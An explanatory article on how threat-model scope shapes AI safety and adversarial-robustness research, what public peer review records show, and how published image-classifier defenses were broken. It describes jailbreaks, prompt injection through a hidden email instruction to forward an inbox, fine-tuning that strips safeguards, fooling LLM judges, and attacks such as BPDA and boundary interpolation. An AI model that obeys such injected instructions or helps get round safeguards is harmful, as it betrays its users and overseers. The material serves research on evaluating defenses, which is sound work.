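# How the scope of peer-reviewed AI safety papers shapes the attackers the field studies

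## Threat models, scope and the public record of peer review

In AI safety and security research, a defense is a method for keeping an AI system behaving as intended while someone tries to make it misbehave. It may be extra training that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or a filter on what the chatbot reads and writes. Researchers who propose a defense normally attack it themselves and report how often they succeeded. Nobody can try every attack, so every such paper covers some attackers and circumstances and leaves out others. Those choices are the paper's scope, and anyone who later uses the result also relies on them, such as a company choosing safeguards or a research team looking for a baseline to beat.

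Early work in the field focused on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe how clearly defined the early problem was. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 steps of brightness, and won if the program then named the wrong object. Researchers had not solved even that problem when the paper was written, but most had moved on to language models, where it is much harder to define what an attacker may do and what counts as winning.

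### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a paper's statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, lists the first three. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists constraints and computational effort as separate items, which roughly correspond to resources.

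A hypothetical company serves a language model to the public as a chat assistant. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it places a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before each user's messages. It keeps the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, on its own servers.

An attacker might try to jailbreak a model with an input that gets it to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Another attacker might never talk to the model and instead use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, if an assistant reads a customer's email, a stranger can send that customer a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in this prompt injection, and a defense built for one may do nothing about the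 other. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its goal under a stated way of judging success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing these rates across different goals or threat models, because they measure different risks.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from black-box access, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker also has the model's weights and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result, so an attacker can use them to work out in which direction to change the input. There are many levels in between, such as seeing the probability of each possible answer. Knowledge of the defense is separate. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle,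 a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even without access to the weights. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a new random value for each query, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

An attacker's options depend heavily on what the company offers. Ordinary users can only type. Some services also allow prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from them. Some let customers train the model further on their own data, which allows harmful fine-tuning, meaning further training that removes the model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident. If the company publishes the weights, theassistant becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A filter on the company's servers doesn't protect those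 copies, so protection depends on tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive changes to the model's weights or internal states, or on unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge so that there is less to recover.

Image-classifier research had no real counterpart to an attacker who retrains a language model to get dangerous instructions from it. As Rando and colleagues point out, anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could trivially make it inaccurate, so researchers left retraining out of their threat models. The language-model attacker can freely damage the model's other abilities, as long as it produces the instructions.

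The attack budget is the number of queries, or the amount of computation, data or training, that the attacker is allowed.

Carlini and colleagues give a scientific reason for writing down a threat model: without one, a claim of security tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. If a company claims only that its assistant is "safe", it can dismiss any successful attack as one it never had in mind. If it claims safety against everybody, someone who can edit the weights can easily refute it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give an example of a testable claim that avoids both problems: 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against an attacker with white-box knowledge who changes each image by an L2 distance of less than 5. (The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes.)

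For image classifiers the idea has an exact form. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image with true label *y*, *L* a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and *D* a measure of the distance between two images. Carlini and colleagues define one common measure of robustness as the average worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

The attacker picks the altered image *x′*, and ε limits how far it may lie from the original. Giving the attacker fewer images to choose from can never raise the maximum, so a narrower threat model always makes a defense look at least as good as a wider one. Researchers can rarely compute the maximum and have to approximate it by running attacks, so a weak attack also makes the defense look better. A good score can therefore come from a strong defense, a narrow scope or a weak test, and readers cannot tell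 which from the score alone.

### Why the attack budget is a scoping decision

Suppose the company's testers send 100 forbidden requests, once each, and one gets through. They report an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who may ask again faces different odds. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, then all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

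$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100 this comes to about 63%.

| Success rate of one try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Two papers could thus correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% against the same defense, because one allowed a single try and the other allowed 100. The table also shows that cutting the success rate of a single try tenfold makes the attacker work about ten times as long for the same result, which is a serious obstacle for a person typing by hand but a minor one for a script.

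The table's figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. The testers' 1% could describe two different assistants. In one, every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, so repeated tries help the attacker as the table suggests. In the other, one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, so repeating a request gains nothing. Attackers who learn from each refusal will probably succeed more often than the formula predicts. A company that suspends accounts after a few refusals can keep *n* low, so a single-try figure may be fair, at least if new accounts are hard to get.

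The same arithmetic limits what random testing can find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. Attacking the system deliberately is a way to find such failures without relying on chance.

### Five kinds of exclusion

A scope exclusion is an attacker, setting or measurement that a paper leaves out, whether or not its authors mention the omission. The five kinds concern budget, access, adaptation to the defense, setting, and how success is judged.

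When a paper limits the kinds of access it tests, it leaves out attackers who have more access to the model. For example, a team might test a chat assistant only through typed messages, even though the company that makes it also sells fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues write that language model researchers now have to consider attacks that use fine-tuning or pruning, which means deleting parts of the network.

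A static attack is fixed in advance and reused regardless of the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider static tests "of very limited utility" because researchers developed every existing attack, and chose its default settings, against earlier defenses. An attack that fails against a new defense may therefore just be poorly suited to it. Their standard example is gradient masking, in which a defense distorts the gradients that some attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, although the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the distortion can find these inputs by querying the model or by optimizing a different quantity.

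Adaptive attacks on language models are hard to build. Text comes in discrete units, which gradient-based methods search poorly, and in early 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did. A research team may leave out adaptive attacks simply because good ones take skilled labor.

Setting covers the conditions under which the model is tested, including its system prompt, whether users can prefill its answers, how long conversations last, and which documents and tools it can reach. Prefilling could count as access, but whether an attacker can do it depends on how the company has configured its service. Setting also includes when the test was run. Companies update hosted models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues complain, so a result may describe a system that no longer exists.

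The last kind concerns how attacks are scored. Early jailbreak studies searched the model's answers for particular strings. Researchers now more often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this can fail. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge, and so be recorded as a failure. In the extreme case, a defense uses the judge as its filter and blocks every answer the judge marks as harmful, which guarantees a perfect score.

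### In-scope and out-of-scope breaks

Suppose a company's researchers publish a paper on a filter for its chat assistant. They claim the filter stops jailbreaks by any user who knows how it works and sends up to 50 messages. Another team studies the filter and gets a forbidden answer with its twelfth message. This is an in-scope break, because the defense failed against an attacker covered by the paper's claim.

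If the filter holds, but a year later the company publishes the model's weights and somebody runs the model without the filter, that is an out-of-scope break because the paper left this attacker out.

Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to judge a defense only by what its designers claimed. If the designers claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance, an attack that succeeds under some other measure of distance is "important and useful research" but does not break the defense. The rule is fair to defenders, who could otherwise never finish their work. But it also lets a team protect its claim by narrowing it, and a sufficiently narrow claim may survive for years without being useful to anyone.

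There is a respectable argument for narrow scopes. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a highly limited threat model that matches real threats poorly, but they defend studying it because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against freer attackers. The narrow test can therefore reveal weak classifiers, even though passing it is only a start. The argument is weaker for language models. Limiting how much a picture may change makes sense for an image classifier, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack. But a harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the user typed, and Rando and colleagues see no comparable limit to place on a jailbreak.

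Every paper has exclusions, and most of them are harmless. An exclusion matters only if the excluded attacker is realistic, that attacker has defeated the defense, and the defeat changes what the paper's claim can be used for. An attacker who can flip individual bits in a company's servers would defeat any amount of refusal training, but an ordinary user of a chat service cannot do that, so this attacker fails the first condition for such a user. The last condition depends on how the claim is used. An attack that needs the model's weights does not affect a company's claim that its filter protects a hosted service, but it refutes a claim that the same filter makes publishing the weights safe. The same test applies to an image classifier from 2018 and a tamper-resistant language model from 2026.

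### Which reviews the public can read

Reviewers can object to a paper's scope before it is published. In machine learning, most peer review happens at conferences, which review full-length papers and rank at least as high as journals. Anonymous reviewers write reports, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and a senior reviewer usually sums up in a meta-review and recommends a decision. A paper's review record is whatever reviews, author replies and decision the venue publishes, and the amount varies a good deal. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, sort venues into closed, partially open and fully open, all of which keep reviewers anonymous.

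NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, publishes only some of its peer reviews. It told reviewers in 2019, and again in 2020, that it would publish reviews and meta-reviews after the decisions. The reviews from those two years are on the proceedings site, which carries only accepted papers. Later ones are on OpenReview, which hosts peer review for many conferences. Under the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference publishes the reviews, meta-reviews and author discussion of every accepted paper, and authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks to opt in. Few seem to take up such offers. For 2021, Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference statistics, counts 9,122 submissions and 2,334 acceptances. It lists 133 rejected papers whose authors opted in, about 2% of those not accepted.

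These records differ greatly in depth. A reviewer with a security background objected that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which defeated 13 published defenses, did not state which attacker each defense had assumed. After the rebuttal, the reviewer was still dissatisfied and found the label "white-box" too vague, since it did not specify whether the attacker could see gradients, scores or only final labels, or how much of the training data the attacker could see. By contrast, one NeurIPS (2019) meta-review is only two sentences long. It mentions that the authors answered "a few" questions but does not say what they were.

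The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the reviews of all papers and keeps rejected papers visible. ICLR (2026) rejected 8,408 papers and accepted 5,355. Under ICLR's 2027 guidelines, papers withdrawn after the submission deadline also stay online. Authors may revise their papers during the public discussion, and the organizers automatically compare each revision with the original. This is about as good a record as one could expect for studying scope, because the objection, the reply and the revised text are all dated.

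The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a similar policy. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, rejected and withdrawn submissions stay public with their reviews, except for those that an editor turns away before assigning reviewers. ICML, the third big machine learning conference, kept its reviews closed until 2025, when it began to publish them for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors agree.

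Security conferences publish much less of their peer review. Since 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has attached to each accepted paper a meta-review of under 500 words, with the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and its remaining concerns. Under the symposium's 2027 call for papers, a shepherd, a committee member who oversees final changes, deletes a concern once the authors have dealt with it. An objection could therefore be removed from the record because the authors widened their threat model in response. The call for the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium has no provision for publishing reviews. USENIX can accept a paper on condition that a shepherd approves certain changes, and the examples it gives include "explicit discussion of limitations". Reviewers may have requested such a paper's statement of scope, and readers would have no way of knowing.

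### How selection limits the evidence

At NeurIPS and ICML, the public mostly sees reviews of accepted papers. If reviewers rejected a defense paper because its attacker was too weak, the public probably can't see that objection, so nobody can use those records to work out how often reviewers penalize a narrow scope. ICLR and TMLR allow a fairer comparison, but authors choose where to submit. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, with 2,385 completed responses, about 30% of respondents said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences. Of the 411 who gave a reason, 235 feared that later reviewers would hold a visible rejection against them. The true share of people who sometimes avoid these conferences may well be higher, because Rao and colleagues recruited respondents through ICLR's own mailing list and so missed people who stay away from ICLR altogether.

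A single review is also weak evidence about the field. *The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Community Should Adopt a More Transparent and Regulated Peer Review Process* (2025) points to experiments at NeurIPS that exposed inconsistencies in reviewing. A reviewer's request for an adaptive attack shows that somebody raised the issue before publication, but the lack of one may only reflect which reviewers the paper got.

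Review records from 2026 need extra care. During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and froze the discussion, so the scores don't show whether a rebuttal satisfied the reviewer. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) also reports that 506 reviewers broke rules on language model use that they had explicitly accepted, so the wording of an objection in a recent review, or even the idea behind it, may not be the reviewer's own.

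Where the reviews are closed, successive versions of the paper are often still available, because NeurIPS, ICLR and both security conferences allow authors to post preprints. Comparing two dated versions shows what the authors added and roughly when, but seldom why. Authors may add an experiment because a reviewer demanded it, because a rival published an attack, or because they had already planned to run it. Unless a reply or an acknowledgment gives the reason, the versions look the same in each case.

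## Image classifier defenses, 2018 to 2024: attacks not designed for the defense

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. Research on image classifiers has mostly used a narrower version, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary photograph that the classifier labels correctly and may alter it only slightly. If *x* is the photograph and *x′* the altered copy, the attacker wins when the classifier mislabels *x′* and

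$$\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the rules allow. A common choice is the max norm, written L∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a typical bound for small color photographs is 0.031, about eight of the 255 steps of brightness.

The standard way to search for such an image is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel (the gradient), moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε. The attacker repeats these steps, often 100 times or more. Under the max norm, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size, which matters in a case from 2019.

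A defense paper can fail by leaving out the attackers that matter, or by including them and then testing the defense badly. Critics were complaining about omitted attackers by 2018, but most of the best-documented failures of the next six years involved bad testing.

### The objection to small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that defense papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They were criticizing papers that cite security as their motive. They exempted older work on spam and malware, which had realistic attackers, and research that studies small changes to inputs for other reasons, such as understanding how classifiers generalize.

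Their argument starts from what an attacker may submit. They distinguished five cases, and looked for a real situation to match each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy of a given input that no person can tell from the original | No compelling example |
| An altered copy of a given input that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
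| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Passing automated face recognition at an airport without alarming the guards |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to get the video past an automated system that compares it with the original. Viewers will put up with odd cropping, a large border or a recording of somebody's television as long as they can watch the fight, and pirates already use all three. A filter that withstands changes of 0.031 per pixel may not withstand cropping, which changes nearly every pixel by a large amount.

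The first row describes the attacker that most defense papers studied. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original (quoted in *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a blog post about their paper by Modern Descartes, 2018). Some attackers would benefit from a subtler change, for instance to deny the attack or keep using it for longer, but they could manage without one. The blog post uses the field's popular example of an altered stop sign. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can hang a fake tree branch in front of it.

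The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that so many researchers chose the attacker who makes small changes to an image because the problem is easy to take up. One short equation defines it, and nobody needs to know anything about a particular application. That seems plausible, though it's one writer's guess. Carlini and colleagues gave a better reason, which is that small changes expose weak classifiers, but defense papers used them to show that a classifier was strong. Many of these defenses also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. As Modern Descartes points out, that helps the simplest attacker, who submits unaltered pictures until one of them fools the classifier. The same post cites a test in which picking the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 28% on ImageNet and 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in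 ten classes.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds anything, the defender can collect samples of the attacker's images and train a detector on them. This usually works, since any fixed method produces images with some statistical pattern. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the detector and produce images without the pattern. Several early papers on detection reported success against attackers who moved first, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke many of those detectors by moving second. Gilmer and colleagues thought clearer rules might have prevented this cycle.

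A static attack, meaning one not designed for the defense, is a good test of whether a defense withstands attackers who don't know about it, but a bad test of whether it withstands attackers who do. A paper that uses only static attacks may therefore have either limited its scope or tested its claim badly, and readers can tell which only from its stated threat model.

### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

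Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested only defenses whose authors had claimed white-box security. ICLR 2018 had accepted nine such papers, not counting two on certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness. Athalye and colleagues attacked each of the nine defenses under its own threat model, using the data and perturbation bound its authors had chosen, so nobody could blame a failure on an attack outside the defense's scope. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

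| Defense | Data | How it obfuscates gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
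| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | It doesn't | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | It doesn't | 15% |

The accuracies are not a ranking, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the bounds differ in size.

Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking that results directly from a defense's design. The design makes gradients unreliable for an attacker who uses them to search for adversarial examples, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

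Thermometer encoding is a clear case of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like mercury filling a thermometer, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged. The encoding's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, with a sudden jump at each level, so a gradient attack can't tell which way to change the pixel. The designers knew this and built an attack specifically for their encoding, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy against it at a bound of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in roughly the right direction. This technique, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), reduced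 accuracy to 0%.

Other defenses disrupt the gradient through randomness. One of the nine enlarged each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one arrangement was of little use for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random arrangements and cut accuracy from the reported 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense first runs the image through a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model, had this problem, and BPDA cut its accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, which was only partially broken, replaces each image with a similar one that a generative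 model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found fooling images that a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged, but the real version altered them, so their best attack worked only 45% of the time.

All seven failures are in-scope breaks. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was tested with an attack that took a single gradient step. The random resizing paper considered an attack over many more random arrangements but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The PixelDefend paper similarly ruled out attacking the whole system because doing so would be difficult and take too much computation. These last two cases come close to being scope exclusions, since both teams knew about an attacker and left that attacker out. But both teams claimed white-box security, without restricting the claim to attackers with little computing power,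 and mistook the limits of their own experiments for limits on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation in any case, arguing that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

The original papers contained warning signs. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should never do worse. Yet thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under its designers' white-box attack and 67% under a black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list several similar checks. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step attack. A larger perturbation bound should mean more successes, and with no bound every attack should succeed. Random guessing should not find fooling images that a gradient attack misses. A reviewer can apply most of these checks to a paper's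 reported results without running any code.

The two defenses that held both used adversarial training, in which designers attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. They look for the weights that minimize the average worst-case loss defined earlier, and approximate the maximum inside it by running PGD on each training image. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the version by Madry and colleagues below what its paper had claimed, though the classifier still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. The cascade version also held, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy, at a bound where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

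Adversarial training also has a narrow scope. A classifier trained only against max-norm changes gains limited protection against other kinds of changes, and Gilmer's pirate could probably evade it. In 2018 the method was also hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet. The best result of that year therefore had much the same narrow scope as the seven failures, but its testing was sound and theirs was poor. Adding adversarial training to thermometer encoding, one of the weaker defenses, didn't rescue it. The combination's accuracy fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, which is worse than adversarial training alone, because the classifier had trained against a weak attack.

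### A detector and its reviewers

By 2019, authors had largely accepted that they had to attack their own defenses. Yu, Hu and colleagues did so at length in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019). NeurIPS published that year's reviews, so readers can compare what the reviewers asked with how the defense later failed.

The paper proposes a detector, which tries to spot altered images and reject them. It relies on two properties of natural photographs that seem to contradict each other. Random noise rarely changes how a classifier labels a photograph. But a tiny change in exactly the right direction will change the label, and PGD finds that direction within a few steps. In other words, a photograph is close to the boundary of some wrong class, but very few directions lead there. The detector tests for both properties:

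1. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the classifier's probabilities move. If they move a lot, it rejects the image.
2. It runs a gradient attack on the image and counts the steps until the label changes. If this takes too many steps, it rejects the image.

If an attacker moves an image just across the boundary of the wrong class, noise moves it back and the attack fails the first test. Pushing the image far enough into the wrong class to withstand noise makes the attack fail the second test. Yu and colleagues described the two criteria as mutually exclusive for an attacker.

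They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and they allowed max-norm changes of up to 0.1, about three times the usual bound and enough to distort the picture visibly. Against this attacker, they reported that the detector caught at least 49% of altered ImageNet pictures with a false alarm rate of 20% on genuine ones. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 26%. These are poor figures for a working product, but an earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost nothing under the same conditions. The detector's designers called their method a significant hurdle but did not claim it was impervious.

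They based the figures on an adaptive attack of their own, which tried to minimize a sum of four terms:

$$\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

The first term rewards a wrong label, and the weight λ keeps it dominant. The second rewards stability under noise, so that the image passes the first test. The third and fourth reward an image whose label changes after one further gradient step, so that it passes the second test. After trying several variations, Yu and colleagues suggested that this "could be the optimal first-order attack algorithm against our detector".

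In the reviews that NeurIPS published, two of the three reviewers had concerns about the attacks. Reviewer 1 wanted more of them, including attacks aimed at the detector, and named the boundary attack, which uses only the system's final answers and no gradients. The reviewer also objected to the use of BPDA, arguing that every part of the third and fourth terms had a gradient and that the authors should compute it exactly. Reviewer 1 added that the results fell short of adversarial training, but acknowledged that the comparison was inexact. Reviewer 2 asked what would stop an attacker from treating the detector as a black box and "basically iterating in the generation of adversarial images until it passes". Reviewer 3 questioned why closeness to a boundary should mark an image as adversarial.

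*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* has two dated preprints, from 16 October and 4 December 2019. The December version has appendices on the three matters that Reviewer 1 raised. Computing the gradients exactly, rather than approximating them with BPDA, made little difference overall. The lowest detection rate was 54% with exact gradients and 49% with BPDA. At a bound of 0.03, the detector caught 84% of altered CIFAR-10 images, while an adversarially trained classifier labeled 46% of them correctly. The boundary attack, run for up to 10,000 steps, made little progress once both of the detector's tests were active. The appendices closely match the review, but this doesn't prove that the review led to the experiments, since the acknowledgments thank only funders.

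### How the detector failed

A few months later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested the detector again in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They doubted that any search could minimize four competing terms at once. They also noticed that in one setting, Yu and colleagues' published attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard measure of the classifier's error and over 32% with another. Attacks using these two measures normally have success rates within a few percentage points of each other.

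The explanation was in the authors' released code. Their version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so it moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient's size. When a classifier is very confident, one of those two measures has a gradient of 0.00001 or less, compared with as much as 1 when the classifier gives two labels about equal probability. The attack therefore barely changed the images on which the classifier was most confident. The detector also left out the sign. Its second test counts gradient steps as a stand-in for distance, which works badly when the steps vary widely in length. The authors said they had left the sign out on purpose when they spoke to Tramèr and colleagues, who thought the detector would probably have worked better with it.

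Their own attack was far simpler than the one with four terms. They first used ordinary PGD to make an altered image *x′* that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. Then they looked for a suitable image on the straight line between this and the original:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Every point on the line stays within the bound, since its distance from *x* is α times the distance of *x′*. At one end, the image is too deep inside the wrong class to pass the second test, and close to the boundary it fails the first. If a stretch in between passes both, the attacker can find it by repeatedly halving the interval, using the detector's output to choose which half to keep. An earlier search over 1,000 evenly spaced points was slow, and it sometimes failed because the right α could be smaller than 0.0001. Halving reaches that scale in about 14 steps.

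The attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to under 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered images. Images that satisfied both criteria existed, but the earlier attacks had failed to find them.

Reviewer 2 came very close to foreseeing the successful attack, which mainly consists of querying the detector repeatedly until it accepts the image, although Tramèr and colleagues also needed white-box access to make the starting image. Reviewer 1 correctly suspected that the attacks were too weak and that BPDA was part of the problem. One lesson Tramèr and colleagues drew from this case was that BPDA works only on functions that are already nearly smooth. But Reviewer 1's specific requests would not have exposed the failure. The December version includes both an attack with exact gradients and a boundary attack on the full system, and the detector appeared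 to withstand them. The boundary attack also partly answers Reviewer 2's question, because it treats the classifier and detector together as a black box. None of the three reviewers mentioned the missing sign, which they could have found only by reading the code or questioning the gap between the two error measures.

Faulty testing caused this break. A broader threat model would not have helped, because the paper's threat model already included the attacker who broke the defense.

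Reviewers later gained another reason to doubt detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a mathematical argument that a robust detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier. Reporting a very strong detector would therefore imply a classifier far better than any that researchers know how to build. The paper applies this argument to many published detectors and finds claims that its authors consider infeasible with current techniques. Tests run after those detectors were published had completely broken many of them.

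### Thirteen defenses that had mostly tried

The detector was one of 13 defenses in the study, all accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one they had chosen, so they did not select the easy ones afterwards. Their attacks got past all 13 while staying within each defense's original threat model. All but one of the author teams replied to them, and every team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

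What had changed since 2018 was the effort that defenders put into testing. By the study's count, the share of defenses whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The requirement had become standard and the defenses still failed. (Researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 with twelve defenses for language models.)

Many authors reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, with few changes. The attack had been adapted to that earlier defense, so against the new one it was close to a static attack. Others designed a new attack whose goal didn't match the attacker's. The best example is asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive their attacks. It has a separate detector for each class. Once the classifier picks a label, that label's detector decides whether to accept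 the image, so an attacker has to fool only that detector. The original paper's attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes together, which wasted most of the permitted change to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defense, it fell from 55% to 37%.

That last figure is well above zero. In this study, some "circumvented" defenses failed completely, while others performed worse than originally reported. Tramèr and colleagues were testing whether the original evaluations were adequate, and they say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit.

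They also warned against turning their attacks into a checklist, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. One of the 13 defenses was close to a deliberate example. It replaced a standard component of the network with one designed to spoil gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that this gives little protection.

Reviewer 2 complained that this study did not state which attacker each of the 13 defenses had assumed. The complaint was reasonable because a reader has to know a defense's scope to tell whether a break fell within it. But Tramèr and colleagues do state in the full version that all 13 defenses claimed white-box robustness and that they kept to each paper's own bounds, so the complaint is mostly about presentation and doesn't weaken the findings.

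In the reviews on the NeurIPS site, Reviewer 3 doubted that the work by Tramèr and colleagues was new, since earlier papers had already shown empirical defenses failing against stronger attacks and most of the 13 defenses fell to existing techniques. Tramèr and colleagues considered the success of existing techniques their main finding, because if known tools can break nearly every defense, the field has a problem with how researchers test, which another new attack won't solve. Reviewer 1 asked whether the lessons could be built into an automatic attack, since authors might neglect strong attacks "intentionally or unintentionally". AutoAttack, the leading automatic tool of the time, had been tried on four of the same defenses, but it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to a detector. According to the NeurIPS meta-review,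 the reviewers had mixed opinions at first but came to favor the paper after several rounds of discussion.

Reviewer 3's doubt implies that a conference that rewards novelty gives researchers more reason to propose a new defense than to re-test an old one with familiar tools. But this study was accepted, so it is only weak evidence that novelty requirements keep such work out.

### A defense at a security conference in 2024

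The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted one defense in 2023 and another in 2024 with even plainer errors than those missed by machine learning reviewers, whose main subject is not security. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes both defenses without naming them. Carlini had by then broken more than 30 published defenses and helped write much of the guidance on testing them.

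The 2024 paper reported over 60% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits against max-norm changes of up to 0.5. No classifier can do this, because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of medium gray and an attacker can turn any digit into the same gray square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which will be right for about one digit in ten. Any figure much above 10% must come from a mistake in the test. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), and attributed this to the defense removing noise from the image. Carlini pointed out in reply that an attacker who did nothing would then have done better than the attacks in the paper.

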